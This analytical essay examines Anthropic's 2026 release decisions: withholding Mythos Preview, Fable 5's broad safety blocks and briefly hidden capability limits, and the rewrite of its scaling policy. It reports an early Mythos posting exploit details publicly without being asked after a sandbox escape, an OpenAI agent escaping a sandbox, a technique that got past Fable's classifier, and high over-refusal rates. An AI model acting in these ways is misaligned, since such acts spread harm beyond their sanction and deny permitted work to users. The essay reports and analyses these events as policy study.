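Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners were the cloud companies Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; and Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about five times the price of Opus 4.6.

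The partners could use Mythos only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored them with probes like those in its deployment classifiers, sorting suspicious requests into three groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm, almost never have an innocent purpose.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit, sometimes do.
- Ordinary dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities, usually do.

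The probes didn't block anything, because defenders need to build exploits to test their own systems. For a public model, Anthropic planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk ones. It would try the new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview itself, but it aimed to eventually let customers use models of the same class "at scale". It was therefore delaying a kind of product that it intended to sell.

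Anthropic withheld the model although no existing rule required it to. A footnote to the system card stated that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the RSP, which it had rewritten in February, Anthropic had assessed catastrophic risks as remaining low. The policy had required the protections on Opus 4, but anyone who wanted to launch Mythos could have cited the company's own risk assessment. The decision was Anthropic's most clearly voluntary one since it kept the first Claude for research in 2022.

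Anthropic also adopted a smaller safeguard for internal use. Before letting staff use an early version of Mythos widely, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, which it had not done for any earlier model. A one-day delay is the kind of small concession that doubters expect safety staff to win, and the check didn't catch everything. In a later test, an early version escaped from a sandbox as instructed, but then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites. The system card attributes the decision to withhold Mythos "largely" to its hacking ability, so behaviour like this may have played a minor part.

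### Who argued against release

Nicholas Carlini, a well-known security researcher who had joined Anthropic about a year earlier, first tried Mythos in February, between events at a wedding in Bali. He found numerous ways into widely used systems "within hours", according to NextDraft's *Up in Arms*, which quotes Bloomberg's account at length. Back in San Francisco, he found that the model could build break-in tools on its own, including for Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. Carlini later said he had found more bugs in a couple of weeks with Mythos than ever before (80,000 Hours, *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, 2026).

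The Frontier Red Team, 15 employees led by Logan Graham, came to the same view. "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different," Graham told Bloomberg, according to Tangermann's *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic's New Hacker AI*. Anthropic opened the model to wider internal use on 24 February.

In March, Carlini wrote to colleagues that Mythos should not be released yet, according to The Wall Street Journal. His message is the most useful evidence in this case. He sent it to colleagues before the announcement, so he was not trying to make the company look responsible in public. A general launch was probably still possible in March, since people seldom argue against a release that nobody is considering.

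The executives made the decision. According to Tangermann's summary of the Bloomberg report, they were seemingly so alarmed by what the model could do that they limited it to selected organisations. None of these accounts mentions an executive who wanted to launch Mythos and had to be talked out of it.

Carlini may have been supporting a plan that the executives already favoured. By 7 April many partners had been using the model for several weeks, so Anthropic was already sharing it at around the time he wrote. But developers also give selected customers early access before they launch a model normally, so the partners' access doesn't prove that the executives had already decided against an ordinary launch.

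Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, probably needed little persuading. He had argued against releasing the full GPT-2 in 2019 and had held back Claude in 2022. But he still had to find out that Mythos was dangerous, and the usual tests were little help. Mythos solved every challenge that Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises, so the exercises were too easy to show the limits of its ability. That ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from specific training in hacking. Anthropic learned how serious the problem was because it employed people who could test the model on real software and understand the results.

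Without Carlini and the red team, Anthropic would probably have launched Mythos with safeguards similar to those on its earlier models and learned about the danger from customers or criminals. The staff therefore made a large difference, although they seem to have done so more by informing willing executives than by overcoming reluctant ones. OpenAI also restricted a model that April, so executives elsewhere could reach a similar decision, perhaps because Anthropic had made it easier.

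Some outsiders worry about this arrangement even when they like the result. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that a technology this powerful "should not be governed solely by the internal judgment of its creators". It calls for independent audits and more data sharing. Anthropic's staff had influence because the company had hired skilled testers and was willing to listen to them, and another developer might have done neither.

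### What withholding it cost

In October 2026, Amodei answered a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. He wrote about Mythos, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," as Constantin reported in *I take responsibility* (2026). Amodei counted four months between February, when Anthropic first had models of this class, and the public release in June.

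Four months is probably too high an estimate of the delay caused by the decision to withhold Mythos. The February version was an early one, and some of the training that most improved the model's behaviour came later. Any developer would have spent part of those four months finishing and testing its product. The decision accounts for roughly the two months between April and June.

If a general release in April would have raised Anthropic's sales by a quarter (the same guess as for Opus 4 in 2025), withholding the model for two months cost the company about 4% of a year's revenue (0.25 × 2/12). Anthropic was earning over $2 billion a year when it launched Opus 4, and far more by the spring of 2026. Assuming revenue of $20 billion a year, Anthropic gave up about $830 million in sales.

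Some of that money only came later, since customers who wanted the model in April could buy its successor in June. Anthropic could also use the idle chips to sell access to older models. If that brought in half as much as Mythos would have, the loss falls to about $415 million. But a model this far ahead might have won customers who stayed for years, which would make the loss larger. Dean W. Ball's point about the value of a model's first few months also applies, because Anthropic kept its best model off the market for two of them.

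Project Glasswing cost Anthropic much less than the lost sales did. The $100 million in credits is a maximum, valued at list prices, which include Anthropic's profit margin. The credits also introduced large customers to a product they would later have to pay for.

Anthropic's staff used Mythos throughout. If this sped up their research, it helped Anthropic against competitors even as the company gave up sales. The size of this gain is disputed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the evidence that Mythos accelerated AI research "extremely limited", and the system card says the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially the senior ones. Even if the gain was large, a developer can use a model internally while also selling it, so internal use is a poor reason to withhold one.

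Even at the lower estimate, Anthropic gave up hundreds of millions of dollars, or about 2% of a year's revenue. That is a material cost, though not enough to endanger the company. The executives must have expected it, because Mythos had the highest scores of any model on a range of coding tests, and businesses pay for coding. Anthropic had nothing comparable to sell them in the meantime, whereas OpenAI had new models on sale when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

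### Chips, publicity and big customers

The best commercial explanation is that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to offer Mythos to everyone. The model was expensive to run, as its price suggests, and was probably best suited to newer hardware that Anthropic and its cloud suppliers would not have in large numbers until late 2026. If so, a full release in April would have made the service slow and unreliable, and Anthropic could present its shortage of computing power as a matter of principle.

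However, a developer that is short of chips can raise its prices or limit each customer's usage, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023. It has no reason to care what customers use the model for. A shortage therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic allowed its partners to use Mythos only for cybersecurity. Under that rule, a bank willing to pay the full price could not use it to write accounting software.

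The free credits are weaker evidence against a chip shortage than they seem. If the partners spent all $100 million in two months, their usage would be worth $600 million a year, or 3% of the assumed revenue. A company with too few chips could probably still spare that much. There may well have been a shortage, which would have lowered the cost of withholding the model and made executives readier to agree. But it seems unlikely to have been the main reason, because Anthropic made better safeguards the condition for a wider release.

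Critics suspected Anthropic of seeking publicity. Within days of the announcement, Marcus bet in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the danger was "probably not as bad as they say" and quoted a friend in cybersecurity who thought it "smells overhyped". The friend complained that Anthropic was boasting of a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate.

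After the announcement, Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, summoned the heads of big American banks to an emergency meeting about Mythos. *Anthropics Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity* describes Anthropic's behaviour as "probably a bit of both" hype and responsible conduct.

In April, Marcus's friend was largely right that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for it. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unrepaired, so publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues tried to make their claims checkable later by publishing cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased findings, which will prove that they had them in April. They promised to release the details within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the software's maintainers. They also had professional contractors review 198 of the model's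 reports. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, though Anthropic was paying them.

People outside the company provided better evidence. The AI Security Institute found Mythos more capable than earlier models. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that Anthropic invited into Glasswing, tried it on more than fifty of its own code repositories and called it "a real step forward". The academic tests in May had similar results. Mythos was therefore about as capable as Anthropic had said, which is evidence against the charge that the company invented the danger.

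Anthropic could have drawn plenty of attention by releasing the most capable model in the world, and it would have earned revenue too. Although a real danger can also be good publicity, publicity explains the decision only if the executives expected the extra attention from withholding Mythos to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and there is no sign that they did.

They also risked the company's credibility. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that people were wondering whether Anthropic was the industry's "boy who cried wolf", and that the company would have a serious problem if the threats never materialised. But some independent observers accepted the decision immediately. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (Willison, 2026).

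A third suspicion, that Glasswing was a way of selling to large firms first, seems unlikely. Many of the launch partners were rich companies, and free credits are a common way to win their business, but $100 million shared among more than fifty organisations is less than $2 million each. To replace the estimated $830 million in lost sales, each participant would have had to spend about $16 million of its own money on cybersecurity work within two months, while it still had free credits. Anthropic also invited open-source maintainers to apply for access, and few of them could pay such prices. A company trying to get the most from big customers would have let them use Mythos for all their work, not just cybersecurity.

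### How much time it bought

By 23 April, soon after the restriction began, a group of users had gained access to Mythos, reportedly by guessing where Anthropic had put it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). Such a leak reduces the safeguard's benefit to the public without recovering any of the company's lost sales.

Two months was also too short for defenders to repair every flaw. Anthropic's 135-day limit for a flaw it reported on 7 April would run until 20 August, long after the public release. Anthropic must have relied on the blocks in Claude Fable 5 to protect software that was still vulnerable in June.

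Other developers caught up within months. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos to become widely available in six to twelve months. By August, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In October, according to Constantin, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at building exploits. The partners therefore had a head start of roughly four to six months on attackers who might use a competitor's model.

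Critics compared Mythos with GPT-2 from the start. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely, which overlooks the small version of GPT-2 that OpenAI published on the first day and the chatbots that Google and Anthropic later withheld. He is more convincing about why the two models were held back. OpenAI's staff had a general worry about what fluent text might do, while Anthropic's had working exploits for software that billions of people use. Anthropic also turned away paying customers, whereas OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019. The delay was also more useful this time, because organisations with early access to Mythos could find and fix their own vulnerabilities. The four institutions that received GPT-2 could study how it might mislead people but could do little to make readers harder to fool.

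## June to November 2026: Claude Fable 5 is released with broad blocks

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it said it hoped to sell models of that class widely once it could stop people misusing them. On 9 June 2026 it released a new model, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with classifiers that sent all requests on certain subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Project Glasswing partners got the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

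Anthropic knew that these blocks would frustrate paying customers, but they also allowed the company to start selling its best model, which its critics think was their purpose. Fable 5 therefore may not be a clear exception to the claim that insiders win only concessions that cost the company little.

### What Fable 5 would not answer

Anthropic set the classifiers to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts at distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one). In the company's own apps, a flagged request went to Opus 4.8 and the user saw a notice. Developers who connected their own software to Fable got a refusal unless they had set up the fallback themselves.

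Fable's cybersecurity classifiers blocked more than Anthropic had planned in April. Anthropic designed them to stop all penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission to find weak points) and all exploit development. In July, it acknowledged that they also blocked "a large fraction" of lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models could find just as easily. The company calls this a safety margin, meaning that it blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin was much larger than at any previous launch.

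The change in biology was bigger. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons, while Fable sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic was no longer sure the narrow filter was enough, partly because the new model was much better at real scientific work. In one exercise, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave the pairs 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all three that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the model could replace some scarce expertise.

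Even so, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its policy's threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, though it called this "a much less clear" judgement than for earlier models. It also put the model in the lower of its two risk tiers for hacking. The company's rules therefore required the older filter against known weapons but not the broad new blocks. Anthropic added those voluntarily, just as it had voluntarily withheld Mythos Preview.

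### How often the blocks got in the way

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. Outside testers found that the rate depended heavily on the kind of work:

- Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. On a test of ordinary professional work, Artificial Analysis recorded only 2%.
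- Fable refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI.
- Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, the same article says.

Vals AI's results also show how much the fallback offset the effect of the blocks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused. When the testers counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th.

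The blocks also made Fable less useful to some programmers. On Terminal-Bench, a general test of coding tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Fable fell back to Opus in 20.9% of its attempts. The new model beat Opus by 5.3 points without the blocks and 1.6 points with them, so Fable's users lost about 70% of the improvement. Chance may explain part of these small differences.

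The 5% average is therefore a poor measure of the effect on the customers who suffered most. A law firm might never have noticed the blocks, but a drug company whose questions nearly all went to Opus 4.8 had no reason to pay for Fable, which cost twice as much per token.

Anthropic made two other sacrifices for the launch. In the month before it, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by transferring staff from various teams. It has not said how many people moved or what they had been doing, but some could presumably have been improving products.

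Anthropic also began keeping all Fable and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days to look for attacks, even for businesses whose data it had previously promised not to keep. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this "carries real costs for us with customers". The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its official evaluation because Anthropic would have stored its secret questions.

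### Limits that users could not see

Deep in the 319-page system card, Anthropic also disclosed that when Fable detected a request about developing frontier models, such as designing AI chips or setting up a large training run, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* quotes the original text, which lists the methods: altering the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

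The share affected was tiny, but a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether Fable had failed or Anthropic had held it back. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and policy experts were accusing the company of sabotage within hours. Dean W. Ball, who had earlier warned about the downsides of delaying releases, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried.

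Anthropic backed down in about a day, apologising and saying that flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, like those about biology. It kept the restriction itself, which Simon Willison thought it should also have dropped (Willison (2026)).

In an explanation that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic could launch sooner and block fewer harmless requests. This makes sense as engineering, but it also means Anthropic hid the limits partly to avoid delaying the launch.

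It is harder to tell whether the limits served safety or Anthropic's market position. Anthropic called them "competitive use safeguards" in one heading of the system card, and said it feared speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards. Dario Amodei gave a similar reason for holding back the first Claude in 2022, which meant giving up a possible lead, so the worry is probably sincere. This time, however, Anthropic restrained its competitors rather than itself. The safety argument works only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies it hinders, which its leaders would naturally believe.

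Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for other subjects. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he concluded that the hidden limits looked far more like protection of a competitive position. He found the biology and cybersecurity blocks frustrating but "intellectually consistent". Anthropic quickly switched to a visible classifier, which suggests that it could have used one from the start, though with more false positives or a later launch.

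The limits probably served both purposes. Either way, they are a poor example of a costly safeguard, because Anthropic gave up almost no sales and hindered its rivals. Anthropic did lose trust over them, and the speed of the reversal suggests that executives had not expected this. The biology blocks also drew complaints, but Anthropic kept them almost unchanged for two months.

### The government forces a withdrawal

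Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. They had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic said the technique had bypassed only the safety margin and had not unlocked any dangerous capability unique to Fable.

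The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. It had been on sale for only three days before spending 19 days off the market. The interruption probably cost Anthropic more than all of Fable's blocks up to then, but the company's safety staff did not ask for it, and the company publicly objected to it.

Fable came back with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. These false positives may have cost Anthropic more than the ones in biology, because coding is a large part of what businesses buy from it. The company was now blocking work it considered routine and defensive, so this extra cost is evidence of the government's influence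 rather than the safety team's.

### The blocks from August to November

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology blocks. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice and retraining it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

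Professional biologists gained much less. Fable still handed off questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Constantin (2026) also noted in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that this dual-use work remained off limits.

By then, biologists had a better substitute in Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in late July and which became the new fallback for biology. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index to Fable's 60, at a lower cost per task, and answered biology questions that were blocked on Fable. Anthropic considered it less dangerous than Fable in that field. Laboratories that gave up on Fable could therefore remain Anthropic customers, which reduced the sales the company lost to the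 blocks.

The restrictions continued in the next two versions. When Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, Artificial Analysis found that fallback models produced about 4% of the output in its index. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that refusals were still frequent on tasks close to biology and hacking. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, got refusals on every long task in its tests and on nearly all of the tasks about therapies.

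Anthropic kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2 in November, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply to use Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version. The broadest biology blocks lasted about two months, but restrictions on professional work in both fields remained after five months.

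### Whether the blocks paid for themselves

Stratechery gives the fullest version of the commercial argument. Anthropic spends billions on models that competitors soon copy through distillation and then sell cheaply or give away. It therefore needs to protect its models, collect data on how people use them, and get closer to its customers. Blocking distillation helps protect the models, and storing traffic could help Anthropic collect usage data. Stratechery thinks Anthropic sincerely believes in its safety reasons, and that every resulting policy "happens to be great for business".

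This fits some of the safeguards much better than others. A company with no interest in safety would still want to stop distillation. The stored traffic would be valuable for training, although Anthropic has promised not to use it for that. Stratechery suspects it eventually will, but that is only a prediction. But refusing to help drug companies and security firms with their main work is bad for business, at least until Anthropic can vet them and sell them Mythos 5, which costs the same as Fable.

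A simpler commercial argument is that Anthropic could not have released Fable without the blocks. The company said much the same in its August post, writing that the alternative to a very broad biology classifier was to hold the model back for "weeks or months". Just over a week before the launch, it had also filed confidentially to go public, so it had a strong reason to want its best model on sale.

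Whether the blocks made or lost money depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. The calculation here uses the earlier guess that a model of this class would raise annual sales of $20 billion by a quarter, adding about $96 million a week. It assumes that the blocks drove away 5% of those extra sales, and that a precise biology classifier needed eight more weeks of work, roughly the time between the launch and the August update. It excludes the June withdrawal.

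| What Anthropic does | Extra sales over eight weeks |
|---|---|
| Releases the model with only its usual safeguards | $770 million |
| Releases it with broad blocks | $730 million |
| Waits for a more precise classifier | Nothing |

The blocks cost Anthropic about $40 million compared with an ordinary release, or a little over 1% of its revenue for the period, but releasing Fable with them brought in $730 million more than waiting would have. The real cost of the blocks may have been lower because chips were scarce. Anthropic planned to take Fable out of its subscription plans after two weeks until it had more computing power, and a request that went to the cheaper Opus 4.8 probably used less computing power.

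The realistic alternative to the cybersecurity blocks was to delay release, as Anthropic had already done with Mythos Preview. The blocks ended that delay, so the expensive decision was the one Anthropic made in April to wait.

The new biology blocks are different, because no policy required them and the April decision had mostly concerned hacking. Anthropic could have launched Fable with the same narrow filter on weapons questions as its earlier models, which would have given many more scientists a reason to buy it. The broad blocks therefore look like a real but modest sacrifice. If executives would have held Fable back for months over biology, as the August post implies, they were prepared to give up far more than they did by adding the blocks.

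### Who set the blocks

Much less is known about the people behind these decisions than about those behind the April decision. There is no known message like the one in which Nicholas Carlini urged colleagues not to release Mythos. Anthropic has not said who proposed blocking nearly all of biology, or whether anyone argued for a narrower filter.

The system card describes a general procedure in which specialists test the model and write up their findings, other employees comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement about risk. Because the model had not crossed the thresholds that would have required stronger protections, the case for the new blocks must have depended heavily on the specialists' results and how worried they were. This gave the specialists a chance to influence the decision, but there is no record of how they used it.

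Dianne Penn, a head of product management, publicly supported the blocks, telling Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, wrote on X that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy", but he expected the company to adjust them. Neither remark suggests a bitter internal dispute. Executives must also have approved moving staff to safeguards work, since a safety team could hardly have taken engineers from other departments on its own authority.

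The blocks were so broad partly because the safeguards staff lacked time to build more precise ones. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had put robustness and coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly". This looks like a bargain in which the company got its June launch and the staff got a filter designed to catch dangerous questions even if it also blocked harmless ones. If executives were unwilling to launch without the staff's assurance, staff who could not vouch for a narrower filter would have had a strong argument for a broad one. Anthropic's leaders had shown in April that they would wait, so the safeguards team probably had more influence over how broad the blocks were than over whether Fable had them at all.

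## 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to pause, and developers discuss shared limits

On 24 February 2026, six weeks before it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its promise to pause. The company argued that a developer that stops alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. By the end of the year, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly discussing limits at which every developer would stop, so that all of them would share the burden.

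### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis by GovAI, the original policy required Anthropic to pause if its protections weren't ready in time. This requirement applied regardless of what competitors were doing, except in an extreme emergency.

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated the protections it plans to adopt whatever others do from those it thinks the whole industry needs. The second list is much more demanding. For example, a developer whose model can automate AI research would need to make a strong argument that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic wrote of these industry-wide protections that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

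Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, but both depend on its competitors. The promise also covers only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
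- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when pausing would cost Anthropic the most.

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals. One is for Anthropic to find more jailbreaks internally than the hundreds of outsiders in its bounty programme find. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments", but says it will try not to weaken them just because it has failed to meet them. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks.

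Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections, which it was already paying for, but dropped the safeguard that might have stopped it from training or releasing a model. It promised to maintain classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, along with the bounties, the access controls and a number of security measures. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July.

### Who wanted the change

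Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, so this change presumably came from Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member defended the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

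At least one member of the safety staff, Holden Karnofsky, had also been pushing for the change, because the threat of a pause put pressure on test results. He defended the new version in a long essay.

Karnofsky, an influential insider, helped remove the rule that could have cost Anthropic the most. This complicates the usual picture, in which safety staff ask for expensive rules and executives refuse. His reason was that a rule that distorts test results can make a company less safe by leaving it knowing less about its own models. But executives had an obvious commercial reason to agree with him, and it is impossible to tell how much he would have achieved if he had argued for a stricter pause.

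Staff kept some influence. Internal experts draft each Risk Report, and most staff can read the final version without redactions. If the executives who approve a report rely heavily on the argument that competitors would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. But an employee who wants a pause now has to persuade executives that the risks outweigh the benefits, rather than point to a rule that requires one, as the old policy allowed.

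### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic argued that the danger to the public depends on every developer. If one stopped and the others carried on, the public would still face the others' models. The company that stopped would also fall behind, no longer able to study the most advanced models and with less money and less influence on regulators. "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," Anthropic wrote. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

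Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement. Its tests had proved ambiguous, so a company that paused could not show others convincing evidence that they should pause too. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the protections required at the higher safety levels were also more than one company could provide alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic said that defining the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them would have undermined the policy's intent.

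The argument is reasonable against a long, open-ended pause, because a company that stopped for two years would probably lose most of its customers and many of its researchers. It is much weaker against a pause of a few weeks or months. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months that spring and remained among the leaders. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. The pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), but OpenAI was still releasing leading models in November.

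The argument also depends on competitors not following a good example, though they sometimes do. Anthropic itself counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies built similar classifiers. But a company gives up much less by copying a framework than by copying a pause, so this is only modest evidence that others would have paused.

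Finally, the argument works only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Every developer can believe that it is more careful than its competitors, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will pause.

### Whether the promise was ever costly

Critics reply that the promise was never a costly safeguard, because Anthropic dropped it once it became expensive. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Many of them now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but to do "nothing that would much interfere with business plans".

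An invented example shows why they have a point. Suppose Anthropic's leaders saw a 30% chance in 2023 that the policy would force a pause costing $1 billion. If they were certain to keep the promise, its expected cost was $300 million. If they thought there was a 90% chance they would amend the policy instead, the expected cost was only $30 million. The board could amend the policy at any time, so outsiders who assumed Anthropic would keep the promise overestimated what it was risking.

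The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic opened Mythos to wider internal use on the day the new policy took effect. But there is no evidence that the company changed the rules because of Mythos, and it then withheld the model from release although no rule required it to. A company that had dropped its promise in order to release everything on schedule would have been very unlikely to do that. Changing the policy before a test result could force a pause was also more honest than changing it afterwards or pressing staff for a convenient result.

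But the critics' claim is too broad if they mean the whole policy. Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirements, at what it calls "reasonable costs", and it still runs the classifiers. It also lost the trust of some people who had believed its commitments. In the language of costly signals, Anthropic had tied its hands with a public promise, but the penalty for breaking it was bearable. The promise to pause is therefore poor evidence that safety staff can win expensive safeguards, though the protections the policy led to are somewhat better evidence.

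### A game between two companies

In January 2026, a month before the revision, Amodei warned that AI companies could face a prisoner's dilemma over their classifiers. Each company would save money by removing its own, whatever the others did, but they would all be worse off if every company did this than if they all kept them. On some models, the saving would be close to 5% of inference costs.

Take two identical developers, A and B, each of which would make $50 million a year without classifiers. The numbers are invented, apart from the rough cost of the classifiers:

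- Running classifiers costs a developer $5 million a year.
- A developer that drops them while the other keeps them can charge less and refuse fewer requests, which moves $6 million of profit from its competitor to itself.
- Each developer without classifiers makes a serious attack more likely. The lawsuits, new regulations and loss of trust that would follow cost both developers an expected $4 million each, because the public blames the whole industry.

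| Annual profit, in millions of dollars | B keeps its classifiers | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its classifiers | A 45, B 45 | A 35, B 52 |
| A drops them | A 52, B 35 | A 42, B 42 |

If B keeps its classifiers, A makes 52 by dropping its own and 45 by keeping them. If B drops its classifiers, A makes 42 by dropping its own and 35 by keeping them. So A makes 7 more by dropping its classifiers whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both drop them, each makes 42, although each would have made 45 if both had kept them. The public, whose losses in an attack don't appear in the table, is also worse off.

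The result depends on how much of the harm's cost falls on the companies. If it costs each company less than $2.5 million, they would make more money if both dropped the classifiers. Neither would want an agreement to keep them, so only a law would help. If it costs each company more than $11 million, either would keep its classifiers even if the other did not.

A safety team can also change developers' incentives by making the safeguard cheaper. Suppose classifiers cost $1 million, as with Anthropic's 2026 design, and the profit a developer can take from a careful competitor falls in proportion, to $1.2 million. A developer that drops its classifiers then gains $2.2 million but loses $4 million, so both developers keep them without any agreement. Researchers can't make a pause cheaper this way. Withholding Mythos for two months probably cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars, nearly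 all of it in lost sales.

Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly. If A drops its classifiers this year and B responds by dropping its own for good, A gains 7 once and loses 3 every year after that. Keeping the classifiers is better for A if it values a dollar next year at 70 cents or more today. At an interest rate of 10%, that dollar is worth about 91 cents today, so the two companies could cooperate without a contract.

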